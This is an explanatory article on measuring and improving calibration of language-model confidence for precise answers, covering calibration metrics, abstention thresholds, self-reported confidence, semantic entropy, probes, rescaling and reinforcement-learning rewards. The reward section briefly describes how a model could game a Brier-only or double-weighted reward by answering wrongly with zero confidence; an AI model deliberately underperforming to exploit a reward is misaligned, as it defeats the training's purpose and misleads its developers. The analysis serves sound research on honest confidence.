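# Calibrated uncertainty for precise answers from general language models in high-stakes use

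## Precise answers, error risk and how calibration is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. People now ask these programs questions in medicine, law and other fields where a wrong answer can do serious harm. Some of these questions have exactly one right answer, such as whether a drug causes a disease, which clause governs a contract or which diagnosis fits a case. Anyone who acts on such an answer also needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Confidence, expressed as the probability that an answer is right, is calibrated when it matches how often such answers are right. For example, about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

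*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) traces the usual measures of calibration back to weather forecasting, where the best known of them dates from 1950. Calibration has become a concern again with language models because they are general. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes how developers built each earlier language system for a single task and checked it against answers that experts had written. A general model can attempt any task from a prompt, without training on that task. If it matched the specialised systems and gave a trustworthy estimate of the risk of error with each answer, a hospital or a law firm could use one model where it once needed many. Whether both conditions hold is an empirical question, but even defining what a test of them would measure takes some care.

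### From free text to an answer that can be wrong

A precise-answer question is one whose answer a grader can mark right or wrong against a fixed key, such as a class, an option letter, a number or a short fact. A language model, however, outputs text. Asked whether a chemical causes a disease, it may produce "Yes", a paragraph that ends in yes, or a paragraph about dosage that never answers the question. Counting errors therefore requires first converting each output into one item from a finite list.

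Zhao, Preston and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Learning for Estimating Large Language Model Errors*, wrote this step down formally. Let Y be the list of possible answers, for instance the options of an exam question or the diseases that a diagnosis may name, and let Q be a rule that sends any text to one item of Y. For an input x, the system's answer is

Λ(x) = Q(LLM(x)),

and if y is the true answer, the risk of error is the probability P(Λ(x) ≠ y). Without Q that expression has no meaning, because a paragraph can neither equal nor differ from a class label. Zhao and colleagues leave out the cases where the model's output is "unsure", so their risk of error concerns explicit answers only.

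Q can mark correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) graded short factual answers by matching them against lists of accepted wordings. One person then reviewed 150 responses, with ChatGPT proposing the labels, and judged 104 correct. The matching had marked 40 of those 104 as errors. The sample was stratified, so these counts do not estimate the grading error over the whole test, but they show how much a strict Q can distort results. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions with short closed answers, uses a second language model as judge so that equivalent formats of the same number are all accepted. However, Kalai and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that model graders may sometimes accept a wrong bluff as correct.

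Some questions have no suitable Q. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones but means land lines. A grader could not judge the response from the prompt and response alone. A question like this is not a precise-answer question, even if its answer is short.

### Where a confidence comes from

A task-specific model is typically a classifier. Its developers train it on labelled examples of one task, and the list Y is part of its construction. For each input the network computes one number z per class, and a function known as softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

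P(class) = exp(z of that class) / Σ exp(z), with the sum over all classes.

Suppose a classifier of drug–disease pairs computes scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the classes "causes", "treats" and "unrelated". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier therefore predicts "causes" with a confidence of 0.67, but that number isn't necessarily reliable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small 5-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

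A chat model also computes softmax probabilities, but over the next token, which is a word or part of one. Multiplying the token probabilities of a response gives the probability of that exact wording, not of the answer it expresses. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the capital of France as an example: the response may be "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these wordings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and "Rome" has 0.1, the model's probability for Paris is 0.9, the sum over every wording that means Paris. The raw output doesn't include this sum. Real answers have too many possible wordings to add up, so confidence in a chat answer has to come from something else, such as repeated sampling, a confidence level written in the model's response, or a source outside the model. Multiple-choice questions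 are an exception because the whole answer is a single token, the letter.

The 0.9 is the share of the model's possible responses that amount to "Paris". Calibration concerns whether that share is also the chance that "Paris" is right.

### Calibration error

Write p for the confidence of an answer and y for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The risk score is 1 − p. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

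P(y = 1 | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

This statement describes a population of answers, so researchers cannot check it on a single answer. They also cannot check it for every value of p with a finite test, so they sort answers into groups of similar confidence.

Take 100 answers from one model. Sixty carry a confidence of 0.9, and 54 of those are right. Forty carry a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of those are right. Overall accuracy is 74%. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

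ECE = Σ (n/N) · |a − c|,

where N is the number of all answers and, for each group, n is its size, a the share of right answers in it and c its mean confidence. The 0.9 answers are right 90% of the time, so they contribute nothing. The 0.6 answers are right 50% of the time, a gap of 0.1, and they make up 40% of the total. ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

Some published figures for "calibration error" use a measure other than ECE. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk applications, is the largest gap in any group, here 0.10. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses a root-mean-square version, the square root of the average squared gap, which is about 0.063 for the same 100 answers. The choice of groups also affects the result. If 57 of the 0.9 answers and 21 of the 0.6 answers were right instead, the two groups would have gaps of 0.05 and 0.075, and ECE would be 0.06. With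 all the answers in one group, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78, and ECE would be 0 because underconfidence in the 0.9 answers would cancel overconfidence in the 0.6 answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of groups.

The measure requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that most current benchmarks already provide both. Yet they found no calibration figures in the public technical reports or model cards of the nine recent models they checked, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

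A model can also get a low ECE without giving useful confidences. If the same 100 answers, 74 of them right, all get a confidence of 0.74, they form a single group whose accuracy equals its confidence, and ECE is 0. This is a better ECE than the original confidences got, but a constant confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to double-check. A model that is always wrong and always gives a confidence of 0 also gets a perfect ECE. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the constant-confidence case as the reason for measuring discrimination, the separation of right answers from wrong ones, alongside calibration.

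### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)².

A lower Brier score is better. Among the answers given at 0.9 confidence, the 54 correct ones contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the 6 wrong ones contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each, for a total of 5.4. Among those given at 0.6, the 20 correct ones contribute 0.4² = 0.16 each and the 20 wrong ones contribute 0.6² = 0.36 each, for a total of 10.4. The sum is 15.8, and dividing it by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.158. A constant confidence of 0.74 scores 0.192, so the original confidences score better here.

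The algebra behind this is short. Suppose answers with confidence p are right with frequency q. Their expected score is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the confidence, and it is smallest when p = q. An honest probability therefore gets the best expected score, which is what statisticians mean when they call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Summing over groups and rearranging, as the derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does, splits the score into three parts:

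Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the weighted average of (p − q)², and lower is better. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps instead of taking their absolute values. Resolution is the weighted average of (q − ȳ)², where ȳ is the overall accuracy; it grows as the groups differ more in how often they are right. Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ) and depends only on accuracy. For the 100 answers, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.004 − 0.0384 + 0.1924 = 0.158. With a constant confidence of 0.74, reliability and resolution are both 0, so the total is 0.1924.

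Resin shows that the danger of measuring calibration alone arises in practice. He re-examined an earlier study in which a method for recalibrating image classifiers scored best on a calibration-error metric. On images from 100 categories, averaged over seven classifiers, the method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by more than 90%, but it also lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the whole Brier score. The earlier study's results did not reveal this damage because they included neither accuracy nor a proper score.

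The Brier score also has a drawback, because a lower (better) score can have several causes. The model may be right more often, its probabilities may better separate right answers from wrong ones, or they may more closely match how often it is right. A reader can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

### Ranking, and withholding the doubtful answers

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination by itself. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

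AUROC = P(p of right > p of wrong) + ½ P(p of right = p of wrong).

Of the 100 answers, 74 are right and 26 are wrong, which gives 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence (0.9 against 0.6) in 54 × 20 = 1,080 pairs, the two are tied in 54 × 6 + 20 × 20 = 724, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the remaining 120. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,080 + 362)/1,924, or about 0.75. If every answer had the same confidence, every pair would be a tie and AUROC would be 0.5, the same as for a coin toss.

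AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so raising 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.6 to 0.95 leaves it at 0.75 but increases ECE from 0.04 to 0.234. Refitting the confidence scale can likewise improve calibration without changing AUROC. Terven and colleagues used 500 labelled questions to refit a language model's confidence in its answers to 1,784 other trivia questions. The Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while AUROC stayed at 0.779. This kind of refitting can calibrate the confidences, but it cannot add information about which answers are wrong.

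Discrimination is what makes it worthwhile to withhold answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as a pair: a classifier, and a selection function that releases the answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise returns "don't know". Abstention may also mean that the question goes to a person. Two figures then describe the result:

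coverage = released answers / all questions,

selective risk = wrong released answers / released answers.

Releasing only the 0.9 answers gives a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 6/60, or 10%. Releasing everything gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 26%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which here has just these two points. The constant 0.74 has only the second point, since any threshold releases all of its answers or none. When only the 0.9 answers are released, 10% of them are wrong, but only 6% of all questions receive a wrong answer. A claim that a system "errs 6% of the time" could therefore refer to released answers or to all questions.

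A good ranking is enough to draw the curve, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out, and the confidences need not be probabilities. But someone has to choose the threshold using labelled questions from the same source as the future questions, and determining how strong a guarantee such a sample supports is a separate statistical problem. If the confidences are calibrated, the threshold can be set directly from the possible losses from the decision.

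### When to release an answer

Let t be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how bad a mistake is. Terven and colleagues score each question as follows: a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer earns −t, and abstention earns 0. If q is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward for releasing it is

q(1 − t) + (1 − q)(−t) = q − t.

Abstention scores 0, so releasing an answer raises the expected score exactly when q is greater than t. Someone who considers a mistake k times as bad as a right answer is good should set t = k/(1 + k). For a mistake 19 times as bad, t is 0.95.

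Kalai and colleagues reach the same threshold with different rewards and penalties. They propose that benchmarks add the instruction "Answer only if you are > t confident" to the prompt and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. That penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the paper) and 9 at t = 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two schemes agree because multiplying every reward in this one by the positive number 1 − t gives the other, and this cannot change the sign of the expected reward. The rescaling matters for training because t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, whereas the other scheme's penalty, t, never exceeds 1.

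At t = 0.85 the 0.9 answers earn 54 × 0.15 − 6 × 0.85 = 3 points. Answering everything earns 74 × 0.15 − 26 × 0.85 = −11 points, because the 0.6 answers lose 14 on their own. Terven and colleagues give a formula that connects this to the two figures for withholding:

reward per question = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t).

For the 0.9 answers that is 0.6 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.85) = 0.03, or 3 points per hundred questions. The reward is positive only if the released answers are right more often than t, and otherwise the system would do better to stay silent. Here are the same 100 answers with the three sets of confidences, under the rule of releasing whatever exceeds 0.85:

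| Confidences attached to the answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Points at t = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for sixty, 0.6 for forty | 0.04 | 0.158 | 0.75 | +3 |
| 0.74 for all | 0 | 0.192 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 for the same sixty, 0.95 for the same forty | 0.234 | 0.240 | 0.75 | −11 |

The constant does no harm at this threshold only because it leads to no answers. The inflated confidences have an AUROC of 0.75 but produce the worst outcome, since all 100 answers meet the threshold. Neither the best ECE nor the best AUROC in the table is enough to identify the best system.

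Ordinary benchmarks correspond to t = 0, where a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. The model then earns 74 points if it gives all 100 answers and 54 if it withholds the 40 doubtful ones, so guessing raises its leaderboard score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, giving no credit for abstaining.

The rule compares t with q, the true probability, but a system has only its confidence p to go by. At t = 0.85 the miscalibration of the 0.6 answers makes no difference, since 0.5 and 0.6 are both below the threshold. At t = 0.55 the system would release those answers because 0.6 is above the threshold, and it would lose 2 points because they are right only half the time. Decisions therefore depend on whether the confidences are accurate near the threshold, and an average over the whole scale can miss errors there. The rule also assumes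 that withholding an answer carries no penalty. If passing a question to a specialist carries a penalty of c on the same scale, the threshold drops to t − c. Finally, the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, although some pharmacy errors are more harmful than others. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own scheme.

The case for a general model depends on whether the model, combined with its risk score and whatever action a high score triggers, is as accurate as a specialist, and on whether the risk score is good enough to act on. A general model can meet one condition without meeting the other. Suppose a specialist gets 80 of the 100 questions right but assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer. At t = 0.85, the specialist loses 5 points and the general model loses 11 if both must answer every question, but the specialist earns 0 and the general model earns 3 if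 both may abstain. Zhao and colleagues reported that a general model met both conditions in a biomedical task, using POLAR, a risk score that draws on sources outside the model.

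## How a risk score is obtained from the model itself

POLAR needs sources outside the model, but many simpler risk scores need only the model. The user's level of access to the model determines which of these scores they can compute. A commercial chat service may return only text. Some services also return token probabilities, and a model with published weights lets users read its activations as well, which are the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

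### Token probabilities

For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. The model already computes this probability when it answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found it well calibrated in their largest models across many tests, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. The same probability can also correspond to quite different accuracy in two models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on US medical exam questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

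Free text is harder to score because multiplying token probabilities penalises length. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. A common correction averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which brings both responses back to 0.9. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but concede that it has little theoretical justification. It also doesn't solve the Paris problem, because doubt between "Paris" and "It's Paris" still lowers the score just as doubt between Paris and Rome does.

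Token probabilities also become less well calibrated when developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model. Part of that work is training on human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer and so concentrates probability on a few of them. Kadavath and colleagues noticed this loss of calibration in 2022, and Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, saw it in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, still found it when they compared the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mean accuracy rose from 68% for the base models to 73% for the chat models in their usual format, but mean ECE, computed over all four options of each question, rose from 0.06 to 0.22.

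### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the wording problem with a second prompt, which repeats the question, shows the model's proposed answer and offers two choices, (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model assigns to (A) is its confidence in the answer, which they call P(True). The method takes one more call per answer when token probabilities are available. Without them, a user can sample the verdict several times and count how often the model chooses (A).

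With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated, and its values were mostly near 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped on short-answer tasks, though less on long ones such as writing code.

The same network produces the answer and judges it, so it may favor its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by placing an identical answer either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's message. P(True) was higher by 0.16 on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference was 0.18 for confidence stated as a percentage and 0.27 for confidence stated in words. Moving the answer into the user's message is a simple partial remedy, which lowered the ECE of P(True) by about 0.10 on average.

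### Confidence in numbers and words

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, which works with any service that returns text. The prompt can request a probability or offer a list of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Tian and colleagues instead converted phrases to numbers using either a survey of 123 people or how often answers given with each phrase were correct on held-out questions.

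Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidences were often better calibrated than their output probabilities. Token probabilities were unavailable for many of the models, so the researchers estimated output probabilities from ten sampled answers. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.078 with the sampled estimate and 0.024 with a stated probability. On science exam questions, a stated probability lowered ECE only from 0.219 to 0.201, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.056. Reasoning before answering did not help. On questions built around common misconceptions, ECE was still 0.350 with one guess.

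The improvement was mostly in the scale of the confidence scores. Tian and colleagues also measured how well each type of confidence score ranked the answers, using the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities did slightly worse than the sampled estimate, at 0.937 against 0.950.

Later results are mixed. In all six chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, stated percentages had a higher ECE than P(True), with means of 0.61 and 0.29. These numbers aren't comparable with Tian's, because the models had to give a confidence for every option, including the three wrong ones. They do show that chat models readily give high percentages to wrong answers they are shown. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence was higher on fabrications than on correct answers in four families of open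 models, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite in two newer commercial models. On 99 trivia questions, confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. These estimates are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. Ordinary trivia mistakes may also differ from outright fabrications. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the questions.

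Meyer and colleagues also kept each answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence again in different words. Depending on the model and the wording, the confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. A release rule tuned with one prompt can therefore release a somewhat different set of answers with another, so anyone who edits the prompt should check the threshold again.

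### Agreement among repeated samples

A model can also answer the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If the answers disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a score called semantic entropy. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are. Two answers go in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. For a precise-answer question with a fixed list of answers, the rule Q already groups the sampled answers.

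In the version that needs only text, s is the share of samples in each group and

semantic entropy = −Σ s ln s.

One of their examples is the question of what the drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Suppose that among ten samples seven mean G12C, two mean G12D and one names a different protein. The semantic entropy is

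0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80.

If all ten samples differed in wording and nobody grouped them by meaning, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. If all ten meant the same thing, it would be 0, whether they meant G12C or G12D.

Entropy is not a probability, so it must be converted before it can serve as a risk score. The share of the largest group, here 0.7, is already on the right scale, but it can rank questions differently from entropy. For example, a question whose samples split five to five between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, which makes it look safer than the sotorasib question, even though its largest share of 0.5 makes it look riskier.

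Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, with ten samples each. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). Grouping can go wrong, for instance when it separates "1998" from "1 October 1998". The larger drawback is the extra computation. Ten samples require ten more generations, and if every answer is different, the grouping compares 45 pairs, each in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) makes the estimate with much less computation by using Bayesian statistics, which combine the samples with a prior belief about how answers spread. Taking fewer samples without such a method makes the score coarse. Meyer and colleagues used three, which allows only four levels of agreement, and got AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 for their two models, well below those for stated confidence.

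Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect sampled confidence to be calibrated in base models. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives 70% of its probability to its leading answer but is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would improve its text predictions, and training on text prediction should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument requires that the model can predict which answer it will reach before it starts writing. This may not be true when the model reasons at length first, and the argument does not cover models later trained for another goal. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated, but chat models and base models that reasoned step by step were not.

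### Probes on the activations

A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum passed through a logistic function, that takes the model's activations as input and returns the probability that the answer is right. Training one requires access to the activations and a set of questions with known answers. Once trained, it takes almost no computation per question.

Such a predictor is least reliable on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor, an extra output on the model itself, to estimate the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. Trained on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on supplying the last word of a passage. When the training covered those tasks too, the last two figures rose to 0.88 and 0.85. Farquhar and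 colleagues also found that a simple probe was less accurate when it was trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains the probe to predict semantic entropy instead of right-or-wrong labels. The user then needs neither an answer key nor repeated sampling at the time of use. But the probe learns to predict whether the samples would agree, so it should also miss errors that the samples agree on.

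### Refitting the scale

All of these scores can be miscalibrated and still order the answers well. In that case a calibration set, a few hundred labelled questions kept apart from the test, is enough to correct the scale. Temperature scaling divides every class score z by a single number T before the softmax:

P(class) = exp(z of that class / T) / Σ exp(z / T).

For the drug–disease classifier with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of T = 2 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51. The developer chooses the T that maximises the sum of the log probabilities of the right answers in the calibration set. Guo and colleagues found that this was often the most effective of the simple methods. Training on human feedback had worsened the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' model, and a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three different tests.

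Platt scaling works on a single score s per answer, which may be a stated confidence, an entropy or the output of a probe:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A·s + B))).

Logistic regression on the calibration set gives A and B. In the example of 100 answers with inflated confidences, sixty have a confidence of 0.99 (54 right) and forty have 0.95 (20 right). With A = 54.9 and B = −52.2, Platt scaling turns 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.95 into 0.5, which are the observed shares of right answers. ECE drops from 0.234 to 0. AUROC stays at 0.75 and the risk–coverage curve stays the same, because every pair of answers keeps its order whenever A is positive. The decision at a fixed threshold does change. At t = 0.85, the system now withholds the forty answers rescaled to 0.5 and earns 3 points instead of losing 11.

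Temperature scaling with three or more classes is a slight exception, because it can change which of two questions has the higher top probability. This follows from the formula in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), in which the top probability depends on all the class scores. At T = 1, scores of (2, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.79 and scores of (1.2, 0, −10) give 0.77, but at T = 2 these become 0.58 and 0.64. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

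### Rewarding honest confidence

Refitting doesn't change the model, but developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the model to state better confidences. The model answers a question and states a confidence c, a grader marks the answer as correct (y = 1) or incorrect (y = 0), and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A natural reward is the negative of the Brier score, −(c − y)², because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

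With this reward alone, a model can earn the maximum of 0 by always answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. Adding 1 point for a right answer closes this loophole. A model that is right with probability p and states p as its confidence then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with accuracy. If the Brier term has double weight, however, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On such questions, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns more on average than an honest attempt.

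*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards and several others on three small open models. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on reading questions with some of the source passages removed.

| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Accuracy: easy, medium, hard |
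|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% |
| Brier only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% |

The double-weighted reward reduced accuracy proportionally most on the hard questions, as the algebra predicts. It did no visible harm on one set of mathematics problems, but on a harder set accuracy fell to almost zero. Training for correctness alone left the models overconfident. Adding a Brier term to the correctness reward, a method that Tan, Lin and colleagues credit to earlier work by Damani and colleagues, gave good calibration on the easier mathematics problems with little or no loss of accuracy. A reward that penalizes overconfidence more severely also gave good calibration there, but it cut accuracy on the easy questions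 in the harder set from 53% to 33%.

The successful correctness-plus-Brier reward is closely related to the abstention rule of Terven and colleagues, where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. If the system releases an answer whenever c exceeds t, and its score is averaged over all t from 0 to 1, a right answer earns c − c²/2 and a wrong one −c²/2. These are exactly half the values of the correctness-plus-Brier reward, so training with that reward in effect prepares a model for users whose thresholds nobody knows in advance.

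### What models learn about their own accuracy

A reward or training target specifies the number a model should produce, but not which internal signal the model will use to produce it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked for that signal. They fine-tuned ten open models, each with a probe on its activations, to predict their own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. They defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gave to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics were absent from the training set.

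Before training, the model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy on the test topics, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure comes from a probe instead of stated confidence, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

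consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H the entropy of the probabilities over them. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is right, its accuracy on that question is 0.97, and if it is wrong, 0.01. Consistency is the same in both cases.

On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, confidence tracked accuracy. One Qwen model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the same model was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though it gave the right option almost no probability on many questions. The confidence of models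 trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency when they were tested on science or medicine. Across all the datasets, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as questions became less similar in meaning to the training questions.

These were small models answering without step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones may behave differently. But Yax and colleagues' explanation does not depend on size. A network can learn a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a truth, and such errors "may not be detectable from the inside". On questions close to the training questions, the model has in effect memorised from the answer key where it tends to fail.

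### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly as model size increased, while other errors became much rarer. If that trend continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of all errors.

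Tan, Sun and colleagues then tested detection methods separately for the two kinds of error, using four models and two sets of questions. The ranges in the table cover all eight combinations of model and question set.

| Score | What it needs | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | token probabilities, one more call | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
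| Semantic entropy | repeated samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | activations, labels | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | activations, labels | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy drops from one of the best scores to no better than chance. This follows almost from the definition, because an error on which all samples agree has an entropy near 0, and no right answer can score lower than that. Meyer and colleagues found such errors on a small scale in newer models, where all three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. The other scores also get worse, but probes hold up best, especially on the dataset that supplied their labels, which fits what Yax and colleagues found about familiar questions.

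If a right answer and a wrong one produce the same signals in the model, any score computed only from those signals must be the same for both. Lowering the threshold, drawing more samples or fitting the scale better cannot separate them. Such errors are the worst to miss in high-stakes use, because the model gives them with high confidence and repeats them when asked again. Telling them from right answers requires other information, such as labelled questions of the same kind, a second model, or the outside sources that POLAR uses.

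A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors. When Tan, Sun and colleagues added a probe on a second model's activations, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose in every combination they tested, by 0.01 to 0.08 for probes trained on the same dataset. Some of that gain may come from using a larger second model that gets more facts right. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also raised AUROC on the errors of a Qwen model more than twice its size, from 0.825 to 0.845.

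## An experiment that combined a general model with outside sources

Errors that a model repeats in every sample are hard to detect from its outputs alone. POLAR, short for Pareto optimal learning assessed risk, therefore compares the model's answers with information that the model did not produce. *Automatic Calibration and Error Correction for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2023) first described the method, and a revised version of the paper appeared at the ACL conference in August 2024. Both versions report that GPT-4, guided by POLAR, outperformed a model trained on labelled examples of the same task.

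The outside information comes from small programs written by experts. For a question about a drug and a disease, one program might search for the word "induced" between the two names. Another might look the pair up in the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, or CTD, a public collection of relations that curators extract from research papers. Each program either answers or abstains. Most abstain on most texts, and none is very accurate.

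### Combining rules without an answer key

Researchers call this approach programmatic weak supervision and originally developed it to produce cheap training labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presented a widely used system for it, which estimates each rule's accuracy only from how often the rules agree.

This sounds impossible, but a small case shows the principle. Suppose three rules answer yes or no, both answers are equally common, and the rules make mistakes independently. Two rules with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

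(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1.

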